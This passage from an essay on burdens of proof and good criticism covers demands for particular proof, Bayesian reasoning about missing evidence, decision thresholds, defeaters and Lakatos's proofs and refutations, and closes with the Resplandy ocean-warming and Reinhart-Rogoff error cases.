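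I think that last condition matters a great deal. If the forecaster has spent a month trying to refute her warm-weather theory, she can describe what she tried and fairly ask the audience what she missed. If she hasn't, asking "why not?" leaves her work to people with less data and less time, and she will learn almost nothing if they don't answer.

### When the critic wants to win

The philosopher Marcelo Dascal, in a commentary on the conference paper, objected that the duty to help can't hold in every kind of debate. In what he calls a dispute, each side aims to win, so a critic who tells her opponent how to answer her objection weakens her own position. He placed Popper's view of criticism near the dispute end of the range, since Popper wanted a decisive contradiction and left no room for hints about how to escape it. At the other end he put Leibniz, who wrote in 1695 that he read other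 people's work for his own improvement rather than to find their failures.

Dascal is right that a contestant owes an opponent no such help, and van Laar and Krabbe's rules are for discussions meant to resolve a disagreement. But rival scientists who want to win are usually arguing in front of editors and colleagues who want to know which of them is right. Dare and Kingsbury (2008) argue in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place* that one-sided burdens of proof belong mainly to law and formal debate, which do not aim at truth, and that in reasoned discourse generally, everyone has to give reasons for their claims. *Missed Opportunities In Argument Evaluation* (2014) considers arguers who respect argumentation enough to strengthen their opponents' positions, and assumes few people would call them worse arguers for it.

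The Popper example also counts against Dascal's point. A critic who shows that a theory's prediction was false has told the theorist exactly what went wrong, whether or not she meant to help. This is highly directive criticism by van Laar and Krabbe's measure.

Macagno (2013), commenting on a later paper by van Laar, points to a more practical difficulty. A critic who asks a vague "why?" takes on hardly any burden but lets the proponent answer almost however he likes, while one who asks for something specific may have to defend the request. Suppose she asks which expert supports a policy, and the proponent describes its good consequences instead. If she rejects that reply, she has to explain why only an expert's word will do.

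*Criticism in need of clarification* (van Laar, 2013) starts from the challenge "Why? Says who?", which leaves it unclear whether the critic wants an expert's word, the word of someone in a position to know, or evidence that many people agree. A cautious critic may prefer to leave it unclear. Since the rules let her stay silent about a claim she never accepted, the only penalty for vagueness is that other people may think less of her contribution. Audiences can apply that penalty by giving an unexplained doubt less weight than an explained one.

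### The rules in a seminar

Suppose the forecaster presents her warm-weather theory, with the figures from her ten cities, to a research seminar. Everyone there accepts the usual way of reading a doubling time off a logarithmic plot, but nobody has accepted the theory, so only the method is a presumption.

A researcher tells a seminar that warmth explains a difference between cities, and a statistician says he isn't convinced. When she asks what would convince him, he shrugs. He hasn't broken a rule, and she must still give the seminar her evidence that warmth is the cause. If she tells him to prove that warmth has no effect, she shifts the burden of proof. If he had said "crowding, perhaps", she could have compared the cities' population densities, and he wouldn't have had to show that crowding mattered.

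A virologist then says that temperature has no effect on the spread. This is a strong denial, so she may ask him for evidence. He might then say he only meant that she hadn't shown an effect. That is a weak denial, so he no longer owes her an argument. People often switch from one to the other within a single answer, and a good chair will ask which they mean.

Next, a modeller objects to reading the doubling times off the plots. This time she may ask him both to explain his objection and to say why the seminar should reopen a standard method. Suppose he answers that the cold cities were expanding their testing and finding a growing share of infections. Recorded cases there would then grow faster than infections, as in the testing objection to her first forecast, and the warm cities would appear to have slower epidemics even if temperature had no effect. This answer meets both requests, and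 she can check it against the testing records. If he had said only that such plots are unreliable and refused to explain, he would have been thwarting her, and the chair could have moved to the next question.

The rules are hardest on a doctoral student who senses that something is wrong with the plots but can't say what. If she challenges the method and has no explanation when the forecaster asks for one, she commits the same fallacy as a modeller who knows his reason and won't give it. That seems unfair to her, and the seminar could miss a real discovery. But she can ask to see the daily counts behind the plots before she challenges the method, and she may find her reason there.

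## When a demand for proof is fair

The doctoral student could fairly ask for the daily counts because the forecaster had them. Other critics ask for evidence that a proponent couldn't have even if she were right. A creationist might say he will accept evolution when somebody shows him a film of apes evolving into humans, but nobody would have such a film whether or not evolution is true.

In "You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof" (2010), the essayist Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized demands for particular proof, in which someone refuses to accept a claim without one named piece of evidence that nobody could expect to see even if the claim were true. A creationist who makes such a demand also ignores the evidence that biologists do have, such as fossils and DNA. Yudkowsky thinks critics are entitled to whatever arguments and evidence people can obtain, but not to pick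 one item and throw out the rest.

### What a missing film shows

The creationist can reply that a film of human evolution would be strong evidence for the theory. By the laws of probability, if finding something would raise the probability of a claim, failing to find it must lower that probability at least slightly. So the missing film seems to count a little against evolution.

In an appendix to the essay, Yudkowsky answered by imagining a time camera, a device that can film the distant past.

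1. If we had a time camera and evolution were true, we would have the film. The lack of a film would then be strong evidence against evolution.
2. If we have no time camera, there will be no film whether evolution is true or false.
3. So once we know that there is no camera, the missing film tells us nothing more: P(evolution | no film, no camera) = P(evolution | no camera).

Statisticians say that the missing camera "screens off" the missing film. The argument also needs the lack of cameras not to be evidence against evolution, and it's hard to see why it would be, since natural selection doesn't need cameras. (One reader suggested that conspirators might be hiding the evidence against evolution, which would give the missing camera some weight, though an absurdly small amount.)

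The effect of missing evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a claim starts with probability 0.5, and a certain piece of evidence would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it's false. If the evidence doesn't appear, the probability of the claim falls to (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9), which is 0.1.

Now suppose that the evidence would appear with probability 0.01 if the claim is true and never if it's false. Finding it would prove the claim. But not finding it would be very weak evidence against the claim, lowering its probability only from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.99) / (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 1), or about 0.497.

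The second calculation also applies to someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a time camera exists, and who is certain that such a camera would have filmed human evolution if evolution happened. The missing film should lower his belief in evolution from 0.5 to 0.497. When he learns that there is no camera, his belief should go back to exactly 0.5.

Showing that a demand for proof is unfair removes a bad objection to a claim but adds no support for it. Evolution, for example, is well supported because of fossil and DNA evidence. If nobody can get any evidence about a claim, its probability stays where it started, which may be very low.

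### Asking what would convince the critic

Yudkowsky mainly objected to people saying they'll take cryonics seriously when somebody revives a patient. Cryonics preserves bodies at very low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them, so nobody could expect a revival today even if it will eventually work. Yudkowsky passed on a friend's comparison to a traveller who won't board a plane until it has arrived. The comparison is fair as a complaint about the demand, but it is too favorable to cryonics, because planes have a long record of arriving. A critic could instead ask how well the process preserves the connections between brain cells, which people can study now, and might still decide against cryonics.

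A reader of the appendices replied that demanding particular proof isn't always so bad. He often asks people he disagrees with to list what would convince them. If they name something like the time camera, he can explain why it's a poor standard. In arguments about evolution, he said, they more often name something the theory rules out, such as a dog giving birth to a cat.

Someone who asks for a dog that gives birth to a cat as proof of evolution seems to have misunderstood the theory, and the request shows the biologist what to explain. The request becomes unreasonable when the person hears the explanation and still refuses to consider any other evidence.

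Another reader described programmers who won't write unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program) until academic studies show that they always save time. No study could show that unit tests always save time, but the programmers could get some evidence by trying them on their next project.

Yudkowsky made the same complaint about people who won't believe that molecular machines are possible until they see one. One reader made the better objection that natural selection has worked on cells for over a billion years, so much better molecular machines would probably have evolved by now if they were possible. Others answered that evolution never produced steel, radio or lasers, and that the forces holding proteins together are much weaker than the bonds an engineer could use.

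### One standard for both sides

The creationist probably doesn't ask for films when he reads about the Roman Empire. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes critics who apply a strict standard to claims they dislike and drop it for claims they like. He imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus, who held that nobody can step into the same river twice, as a cattle thief in the Old West. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that nothing stays the same, so the cow in front of them isn't the one they bought. But when he deposits his money in a bank, he expects the banker to treat him as the same man the next day.

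In Alexander's scientific example, some economists find that a minimum wage helps the economy, with p < 0.05, meaning that results at least this strong would turn up less than one time in twenty if the minimum wage had no effect. An official called the Science Czar asks for p < 0.01, and they provide it. He then objects that the study only shows a correlation. When the world's governments split their countries in half for ten years to run a randomized trial, he worries that other teams ran similar trials and never published them.

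These concerns are reasonable. But then another team studies six restaurants in Ohio and finds that the minimum wage made things slightly worse, though the result isn't statistically significant. The Czar announces that this settles the question.

Alexander considers an objection fair if the critic would apply it to everything else, including the evidence for his own view. A comparison case can help test this. Alexander says he could have checked a probabilistic argument for the Gospels by seeing whether it worked equally well for Mormonism. He has no complaint about people who are equally strict with everyone, such as the statistician Cosma Shalizi, who doubts the statistics behind IQ.

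Strictness can even improve a judgement if it applies to everyone. In *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, Dare and Kingsbury give the example of orchestras that put a screen between the judges and the players at auditions. The screen hid some information about every candidate, and that information had been misleading the judges.

However, an unfair critic can still be right. Correlational studies of the minimum wage are weak evidence no matter who points it out, and the economists still have to deal with that weakness. They learn from the Ohio episode not to rely on the Czar's summary of the evidence.

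People can also fail the test when they have a good reason for treating two cases differently. Alexander accused the journalist Matt Yglesias of demanding that humanitarian air strikes do more good per dollar than malaria prevention, a standard that no existing government programme could meet, and suggested that Yglesias wouldn't apply it to public broadcasting. But air strikes kill people, which may be a good reason to hold them to a stricter standard than public broadcasting. So applying one standard to both sides can't always mean asking for the same amount of evidence.

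### Unlikely claims

Some claims need more evidence because they start out less likely. Suppose a study of a treatment gives a positive result with probability 0.9 if the treatment works and 0.1 if it doesn't. If the treatment initially had an even chance of working, one positive study raises the probability that it works to 0.9. If it had one chance in 1,000, the same study raises that probability to only about 0.009, and it would take four independent positive studies to reach about 0.87.

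A critic who accepts one study of the first treatment and asks for four of the second is therefore using the same rule for both. Alexander complains about the opposite case, a mistake he often sees in medicine. People get excited about a new study showing that some mineral cures cancer, and explain away twenty earlier studies that found no effect. They could apply all those explanations to the new study too, and the twenty results are a reason to be more suspicious of it.

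The weak point is the starting probability, since a critic who dislikes a claim can choose a low one. He should say where it comes from. If he can point to a long list of supplements that failed when tested against cancer, that's a good reason for a low number. If the idea just sounds silly to him, the proponent can reasonably ask him to try the calculation with a higher one.

This is also the best way to understand the common view that new theories carry a heavier burden than established ones. Dare and Kingsbury think the burden only seems heavier. Both theories face the same standard, but supporters of the established one can point to existing work. On this view, a scientist who appeals to a consensus is summarizing the evidence behind it, and the consensus isn't itself evidence. That goes a little too far, because an outsider can learn something when many people check a result separately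 and agree. Still, a critic who cites a consensus should be able to say what it rests on.

### Evidence that should already exist

A demand for proof is also fair if the evidence would probably be easy to produce were the claim true. Suppose a company says that patients abroad have taken its drug safely for ten years. It ought to have records. Suppose also that it would produce them with probability 0.9 if the drug were safe and 0.1 if it weren't. If it doesn't produce them, belief in the drug's safety should fall from 0.5 to 0.1, as in the first calculation above.

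The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, discuss the argument that a drug isn't toxic because nobody has observed a toxic effect. This is an argument from ignorance, which textbooks often list as a fallacy. Hahn and Oaksford think it can be a good argument if the drug has been through a proper test. Its strength depends on the test's sensitivity (the probability of seeing a toxic effect if the drug is toxic), its selectivity (the probability of seeing none if it isn't) and the prior probability that the drug is toxic:

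P(not toxic | no effect seen) = selectivity × P(not toxic) / [selectivity × P(not toxic) + (1 − sensitivity) × P(toxic)]

For example, suppose there is a 20% chance that a drug is toxic, meaning that it causes a liver injury in one patient in 1,000, and that this injury has no other cause. If the drug is toxic, a trial with 100 patients has only about a 10% chance of revealing it. If nobody in the trial is injured, the probability that the drug is toxic falls from 20% to about 18%. With 3,000 patients, the chance of detecting a toxic drug rises to about 95%, and if nobody is injured, the probability that the drug is toxic falls to about 1%.

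So if nobody is injured, the small trial gives almost no evidence that the drug is safe, while the large one gives quite convincing evidence. A regulator can fairly ask for the large trial, because a safe drug would pass it. But a regulator who wants proof that the drug will never injure anyone is demanding particular proof, since no trial could provide that even for a perfectly safe drug.

Hahn and Oaksford use the same formula to explain why the lack of disproof is a bad argument that ghosts exist. We have no test that would be likely to detect a ghost if there were one, and most people consider ghosts very unlikely to begin with. They add that for many clinical and psychological tests, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one.

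### When one mistake costs more than the other

People often have to act before they know whether a claim is true. Let p be the probability that some danger is real. C is the harm from acting needlessly, and L is how much worse off people are if the danger is real and they fail to act than if they had acted.

| | The danger is real (probability p) | There is no danger (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
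| Act | 0 | C |
| Don't act | L | 0 |

The expected loss is (1 − p)C from acting and pL from not acting. Acting is better when pL > (1 − p)C. Adding pC to both sides gives p(C + L) > C, so the rule is to act when p > C/(C + L).

Dare and Kingsbury describe a handyman whose ladder is too short to clean the gutters of a two-storey house. The owner offers his own, and the handyman wants to know it's safe. "Better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls", they write. If a fall is 100 times as bad as a dirty gutter, the handyman should stay off the ladder when the chance it's unsafe is above 1/101, or just under 1%. The owner therefore has to make him about 99% sure that the ladder is safe, and the handyman doesn't have to show that anything is wrong with it.

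*The Uncertainty of Proof* derives the same kind of threshold for juries, citing a 1968 article by J. Kaplan on decision theory. Here the action is to convict, C is the harm of convicting an innocent person, and L is the harm of acquitting a guilty one. If it's better for 100 guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to go to jail, C is 100 times L and the jury should be about 99% sure before it convicts.

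The rule tells people how to act, and they can follow it without changing what they believe. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, point out that the man who refuses to climb needn't think the ladder is unsafe. He can be undecided, or even think it's probably fine. Similarly, people can show that a danger is worth guarding against at a probability of 5% without showing that it's likely, and a critic who says it's unlikely hasn't shown that people should ignore it.

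Aijaz and his colleagues distinguish the duty to have evidence from the duty to provide it. They think one side has a greater duty to have evidence only when being wrong on that side would have worse consequences. If a driver who is late for an appointment reaches a fork in the road, and a wrong turn would delay him equally either way, he needs no more evidence to go left than to go right. And if people only want to know what is true, neither side can need stronger evidence than the other, because whatever makes a claim more likely makes its denial less likely by the same amount.

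But even then, the duty to provide evidence can be uneven, because letting claims such as "dinosaurs are extinct" stand by default saves time. Aijaz and colleagues seem right to suggest that Dare and Kingsbury found uneven burdens to be rare because they were thinking about the duty to have evidence rather than the duty to provide it.

People also disagree about whether courts are a good model for ordinary arguments. According to *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), Hahn and Oaksford complained of a "hasty transference" of legal ideas about the burden of proof. The paper defends the legal model with an example from the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in his property, and B is against it. M won't invest unless he is convinced the property is profitable, so if M stays in doubt, B gets his way even if he says nothing.

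Wigmore's example works because M has to choose between two actions. If he were only curious about property prices, he could leave the conversation somewhat more or less confident than before, and nobody would have won by default. So the legal model seems to fit arguments that end in a decision, but not necessarily others. A critic who says a claim "hasn't met the burden of proof" should be able to say what the decision is.

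The rule is also easy to abuse. A proponent who says a loss would be a million times as bad as the cost of preventing it needs a probability of only about one in a million to justify the spending, and almost anyone can make a disaster sound that likely. But she also has to support her claim about the size of the loss. The critic can also ask what else people could do with the money, since they can't pay to prevent every disaster somebody describes.

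### Drugs and ulcers

In the United States and Europe, a company has to show regulators that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. *Allocation of Burdens* (2018), a chapter in a textbook on American evidence law, lists three considerations behind legal burdens of proof: policy, possession of evidence and probabilities. All three seem to support making the company provide the evidence. Patients need protection from harmful drugs, the company has the laboratory records and can run the trials, and most drugs that enter clinical trials never win approval.

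Dare and Kingsbury discuss two everyday rules about proof that seem to conflict for drug companies. Taxpayers have to prove their income because they have the records. But the buyer of a used car has to check it himself, even though the seller knows more about it, because the seller has a motive to hide its faults. A drug company has both the records and a motive to hide faults, and patients can't check a pill themselves. So it makes sense for the company to produce the evidence and for an independent regulator to check it.

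How strong the evidence for a drug must be depends on the disease. When safe headache pills are already in the shops, approving a bad new one might do nine times as much harm as withholding a good one, so regulators should be 90% sure that a new pill does more good than harm before they approve it. For a fatal disease with no treatment, withholding a good drug might do four times as much harm as approving a bad one, so 20% would be enough. If regulators insist on 90% there too, some patients will die waiting for a drug that the regulators already think will probably help.

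In the early 1980s most doctors thought excess acid caused stomach ulcers. In 1983 Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, was involved. That year the Australian Gastroenterology Society rejected eight of the 67 submissions to its annual meeting, including Marshall's. In 1988 he and Warren compared antibiotics with the standard treatment in a double-blind trial, which Dare and Kingsbury say clearly showed the bacterium's role. The US National Institutes of Health didn't recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

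Dare and Kingsbury think gastroenterologists demanded too much proof of the bacterial theory, but they accept that doctors had some reason to be slow in changing the treatment. They quote a critic of the usual story who says that acid-blocking drugs healed about 95% of ulcers within weeks and were remarkably safe, while the antibiotics had side effects. (The healing rate overstates how well the old treatment worked, because the ulcers often came back when patients stopped taking the drugs.) So doctors could fairly ask for more evidence before prescribing antibiotics, but that was no reason to keep Marshall's report out of the meeting.

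## What a specific objection points at

A gastroenterologist who objected to Marshall's theory of ulcers might have thought that his samples were contaminated, or that the bacteria move into ulcers caused by something else. The first objection is about his data and the second is about an inference. Most objections to scientific theories are about one of eight kinds of thing. The table shows how a critic might object to each of them in the forecast of 102,400 cases, which came from N = N0 × 2^(t/T).

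| Target | Objection to the forecast | What the two of them could check |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The health department counted some patients twice | Patient records |
| Definition | "Case" includes people with a cough who never took a test | The department's reporting rules |
| Premise | Growth won't stay exponential for a month, because people will stay at home | Travel data, and what happened in places with earlier outbreaks |
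| Inference step | 102,400 cases doesn't mean that the hospitals will be full | The share of cases that need a bed, and the number of beds |
| Equation | The formula has no term for people who have recovered and can't catch the virus again | The same forecast with that term added |
| Parameter | T is 5 | Case counts, testing records and hospital admissions |
| Code | The spreadsheet stops reading the case counts at row 20 | The spreadsheet |
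| Fit between model and world | The formula treats the region as one population, but nearly all the cases are in two prisons | Case counts by place |

The categories overlap, and it doesn't matter much whether an objection about people staying at home counts against a premise or the equation, as long as both sides know what to check. Confusing the code with the equation does more harm, because a program can carry out a bad formula perfectly. A proponent who has checked her code hasn't answered a critic who thinks the formula is wrong.

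Parameter objections are often the easiest to deal with, because the forecaster can change the number and rerun the model. Objections about fit are harder, because the critic has to explain why a particular omission would change the answer.

### Rebutting and undercutting

Objections also differ in how they affect the conclusion. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, calls reasoning defeasible when new information can force us to give up a conclusion even though we keep all the premises. For example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Then an ornithologist tells her that some aren't. Pollock calls this a rebutting defeater, because it gives her a reason to deny the conclusion.

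Next Simon, whom she trusts, tells her that Herbert is incompetent. Simon hasn't said anything about swans, and Herbert could be right by accident, but she can no longer infer from Herbert's testimony that some swans aren't white. Pollock calls what Simon told her an undercutting defeater. Her own observations now support her original conclusion again, until she sees a black swan in Australia.

Rebuttal works in both directions. If Jones comes into a windowless room and says it's raining, and Smith, who is equally reliable, comes in and says it isn't, each report counts against the other. Pollock thinks the people in the room should believe neither. Undercutting works in only one direction, since Herbert's opinion about swans is no reason to doubt Simon.

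The forecaster needs to know which kind of objection she is facing. If a critic shows her that hospital admissions are doubling every five days, he has rebutted her figure of three days, and she has to weigh his evidence against hers. If he shows her that tests were finding a growing share of infections, he has undercut her figure, because her case counts no longer support it. But his objection alone doesn't support a figure of five days either. Critics often wrongly treat a flaw in the evidence for a claim as evidence that the claim is false.

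Philosophers still argue about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has claimed that it depends on what a person believes about the basis of her own beliefs, and *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo, 2016) defends Pollock's account against him. Either way, a critic should find out what evidence the proponent is relying on. If the forecaster got her doubling time from hospital bed data, the testing objection doesn't undercut her argument.

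### Euler's formula and the inner triangle

Mathematics has a clear example of the difference between a bad proof and a false theorem. Around 1750, Leonhard Euler noticed that in many polyhedra (solids with flat faces), the number of vertices (corners) minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2, or V − E + F = 2. A cube, for example, has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

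The philosopher Imre Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, retold the history of this formula as an argument in a classroom. The teacher presents a proof that comes from Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published it in the 1810s. For a cube it goes like this:

1. Imagine that the cube is hollow and made of thin rubber. Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat. Only a face has gone, so V − E + F should now be 1, and it is: 8 − 12 + 5.
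2. Draw a diagonal across each face that isn't a triangle. Every diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the total stays at 1. There are now ten triangles, and 8 − 17 + 10 = 1.
3. Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one face and one edge, or one face, two edges and a vertex. The total stays at 1 in both cases. At the end a single triangle remains, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1.

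A pupil called Gamma points out that he could remove a triangle from the middle of the network, like a piece from a jigsaw puzzle. That takes away a face but no edges or vertices, so the total drops to 0. The third step is therefore false as the teacher stated it. But a cube still has V − E + F = 2, so the triangle doesn't refute the theorem. Lakatos calls it a local counterexample because it refutes a lemma (a smaller claim that the proof relies on), whereas a global counterexample refutes the theorem itself.

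The teacher repairs the step by saying that he will remove only triangles on the boundary. Gamma then removes eight of the ten, each of them on the boundary when its turn comes, in an order that leaves two separate triangles and a total of 2. The teacher retreats to the claim that some order of removal works. Another pupil complains that he hasn't said what the order is, or shown that there is one. (There is one for every polyhedron that can be deformed into a sphere.)

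A picture frame is a much more serious counterexample. If its corners are mitred, it has 16 vertices, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. This makes it a global counterexample, so no repair to the third step can make the theorem true. It is also a local counterexample, because a rubber frame with one face cut out still can't be stretched flat, as the first step requires. In Pollock's terms, the inner triangle undercuts the theorem and the picture frame rebuts it. Unlike with other rebuttals, though, nobody has to weigh the frame against the proof, because one real counterexample is enough to refute the theorem.

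Whether it is a real counterexample depends on what counts as a polyhedron. A pupil called Delta proposes a new definition each time someone finds an awkward solid, and Alpha sarcastically suggests defining a polyhedron as anything that satisfies the formula. Lakatos calls Delta's method monster-barring. He took several of Delta's definitions from papers that the French mathematician Ernest de Jonquières wrote in 1890 to defend the theorem.

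Still, some arguments about definitions are worth having. If the frame's corners aren't mitred, its front and back are single ring-shaped faces, and the count is 16 − 24 + 10 = 2, provided that a ring counts as a face. According to *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009), the formula turned out to identify an important class of polyhedra, those topologically the same as a sphere. This restriction is better than Delta's because it also explains why the first step of the proof works for some solids and fails for others.

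### Four tests of a usable objection

A proponent can do something with an objection if it

1. locates a part of the theory,
2. says what is wrong with that part,
3. shows how much the conclusion would change, and
4. says what would answer it.

These tests don't measure whether an objection is true. The critic who insisted on T = 5 passed most of them but was probably wrong about Europe.

An objection that names a specific part of an argument gives the proponent somewhere to start. A better reason for requiring critics to name the part is that others can then show when they are wrong. Anyone can check a claim that the third step of a proof fails, and may find that the step holds, but if a critic says only that the proof seems shaky, nobody can show that he is mistaken.

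An objection needs to identify a fault as well as a location. Before Gamma thinks of the inner triangle, he says that he dislikes the third lemma and suspects there are other ways a triangle can come out. The teacher replies, "Suspicion is not criticism." That is a little harsh, because another pupil's question about whether every polyhedron can be stretched flat was also only a suspicion, and that step later failed. A suspicion about a particular step gives more direction than "prove it", and people should mention such suspicions. But the teacher could have spent a week looking for what bothered Gamma, whereas checking the triangle took a minute.

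Critics should show that an alleged error could materially change the result, because a scientific paper contains hundreds of choices and its authors can't defend all of them at once. A critic who lacks the authors' data can still say which way he thinks the error pushes the result and by how much at most, and the authors can then work out the actual effect.

A critic who says in advance what would answer his objection can't easily reject every reply. If he has said that hospital data would settle the matter, he can't easily call that data unreliable later. Some valid objections can't be answered with the available evidence. The critic should say so, because the forecaster can then widen her range instead of looking for records that don't exist.

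### Answering the objection and changing the critic's mind

A critic can get the answer he asked for and remain unconvinced. In *Is That Your True Rejection?* (2008), Yudkowsky describes people who hear his ideas about superintelligent machines and reply that he has no PhD. He doubts that a PhD would persuade them, and expects they would then tell him to come back with tenure at a major university. He thinks they rejected the idea at once because it sounded like science fiction, and came up with the objection about the PhD when somebody asked them for a reason.

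Yudkowsky thinks this happened to Eric Drexler, who proposed building machines out of individual molecules. People asked Drexler for technical details or told him to get a PhD. He spent six years working out the details and got a PhD for it, but Yudkowsky never heard that any of them changed their minds. This is an anecdote, and some of these critics may have read the details and found them unconvincing. Still, before spending six years on an objection, it is worth asking whether an answer would make a difference.

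A point is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their mind about the conclusion. The forecaster can test for one by asking, "If I showed you that T really is 3, would you accept the forecast?" If the critic says no, the doubling time isn't his crux, and they should find out what is before she spends a month on testing records. Ideally they look for a crux they share. If she would withdraw the forecast if she learned that T is 5, and he would accept it if he learned that T is 3, they can stop arguing about everything else.

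A crux can differ from what Yudkowsky calls a true rejection, which is whatever first caused the person to reject the idea. Someone may have dismissed a theory because it sounded silly and later found a good reason against it, which is now his crux. One reader of the essay pointed out that there may be no single true objection, because several considerations can add up. In that case, answering one of them won't change the critic's mind, though it should make him a little less confident in his rejection.

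Yudkowsky admits that people's real reasons for disagreeing are often hard to uncover. They may come from intuitions they can't put into words, professional habits or fear of having been wrong. He suggests that people ask each other about intuitions and professional habits, and let each person consider the embarrassing possibilities privately. This seems sensible, because diagnosing critics' motives doesn't answer their objections.

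Cruxes matter most when two people are trying to agree. But an author who wants to know whether her paper is right has to answer a good objection even if the critic doesn't care about the answer.

### An outsider checks a paper in *Nature*

In autumn 2018, Laure Resplandy, Ralph Keeling and eight co-authors published a new estimate of how fast the oceans are warming. The sea gives off gas as it warms, so they used measurements of oxygen and carbon dioxide in the air instead of thermometers in the water. They subtracted the effects of burning fossil fuels and other causes, and attributed the remaining trend to warming. According to the press release, the oceans had absorbed 60% more heat per year than scientists had thought.

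Nic Lewis, an independent researcher who had published his own estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, found a discrepancy on the paper's first page by mental arithmetic. The paper reported a total change of 23.2 units between 1991 and 2016, or about 0.9 a year, but gave the trend as 1.16 a year (Lewis 2018). He fitted a line to the paper's published data and got 0.88. That trend corresponds to 10.1 zettajoules of heat a year (a zettajoule is 10^21 joules), about average among existing estimates, instead of the paper's 13.3.

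He also objected to the margin of error, and this objection turned out to be more important. If an instrument leaks and its readings drift by the same unknown amount every year, the drift adds directly to the measured trend, and a longer record doesn't reduce it. But if a calculation treats each year's error as independent, the errors mostly cancel, and 25 years of data look much more precise than they are. Lewis thought the paper's calculation did this. He calculated an uncertainty of ±0.56 in the trend, whereas the paper gave ±0.15 in one place and ±0.18 in another.

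Lewis's objection did well on all four tests. He named the trend and the treatment of errors, explained what was wrong with them and calculated the effect on the results. He emailed Resplandy on the day the news coverage appeared, asking her to look into the difference between their figures. He posted his article five days later. He said the work had taken a few hours and used only published information.

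Eight days later, Keeling (2018), in *Resplandy et al. correction and response*, thanked Lewis and accepted responsibility, since he was in charge of the oxygen measurements. Keeling and his coauthors had indeed treated systematic errors as random ones. Lewis had suggested that the trend was too high because the computer code left out a subtraction. Keeling instead attributed the problem to a fit that gives more weight to years with smaller stated errors. Because those errors were wrong, the fit was wrong too. Lewis's guess about the cause turned out to be wrong, but he was right that the published trend didn't match the published data, and that was enough for Keeling and his coauthors to find the mistake.

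The corrected estimate was 12.1 ± 7.2 zettajoules a year, compared with 13.3 ± 2.0 originally. The central figure changed little, but the range widened from about 11–15 to about 5–19, which is too wide to show that the oceans are warming faster than other methods suggest. Lewis's objection therefore weakened the support for the paper's claim but did not show that the claim was false.

In September 2019, *Nature*'s editors asked for a retraction because of these weaker implications, and the authors agreed (Retraction Watch, *Nature paper on ocean warming retracted*, 2019). The authors maintained that their method was valid and published a corrected version in another journal, with an estimate of 12.9 ± 7.9.

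*Resplandy et al. Part 5* (Lewis, 2019) complained that the correction had also changed an unrelated assumption, which offset much of the reduction. Keeling's figures support this. The correction lowered the estimate of how much oxygen land plants exchange for each unit of carbon, which added 0.15 to the trend. Without that change, the corrected trend would have been about 0.90, very close to Lewis's 0.88. Keeling cited studies of wood that support the lower value, and it may well be better. But the retraction notice says only that the corrections didn't substantially change the central estimate, not that fixing the statistics alone would have cut it by about a fifth.

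The objection mattered a great deal for this paper but had very little bearing on whether the oceans are warming. Carbon Brief, a climate news site, removed the study from an article about ocean warming and noted that none of the article's conclusions changed.

### How much the spreadsheet error mattered

In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economic growth falls sharply in countries whose public debt exceeds 90% of GDP. In 20 advanced economies between 1946 and 2009, they found average growth of about 3% a year when debt was between 60% and 90% of GDP, and −0.1% when it was higher. Politicians used the result to argue for cutting government spending.

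Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts, tried to reproduce these figures from the public data and couldn't. His professors assumed at first that he had made a mistake. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent him their working spreadsheet. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013), in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?*, used it to show that average growth above 90% was really 2.2%. They found four problems:

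- A formula in the spreadsheet averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of 30 to 49, which left out five countries. One of them was Belgium, which had 25 years of high debt.
- Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the early post-war years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, without explaining why.
- They gave every country the same weight, however many years it had spent above 90%.
- They had copied one figure for New Zealand as −7.9% instead of −7.6%.

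The spreadsheet error became famous. World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013) credits the whole −0.1% to it, but Herndon and his colleagues calculated the effect of each problem alone and in combination, and got a different answer:

| What the calculation includes | Average growth when debt is above 90% |
|---|---|
| None of the problems | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
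| Excluded years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weights only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and excluded years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal weights | 1.4% |
| Excluded years and equal weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three and the copying error | −0.1% |

The total change is 2.3 percentage points. The excluded years and equal weights together account for 1.9 points, or about 83%. Adding the spreadsheet error to them takes off another 0.3 points, about 13%, and the copying error accounts for the last 0.1. (The spreadsheet error's share depends somewhat on the order of the corrections and can be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5 points.)

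The case of New Zealand shows why two modest problems together distorted the result so much. Its public debt was above 90% of GDP for five years, during which growth averaged 2.6%. Reinhart and Rogoff left out four of those years and kept 1951, when the economy shrank by 7.6%. Because they weighted countries equally, that one year counted for one-seventh of the result, as much as Britain's 19 years.

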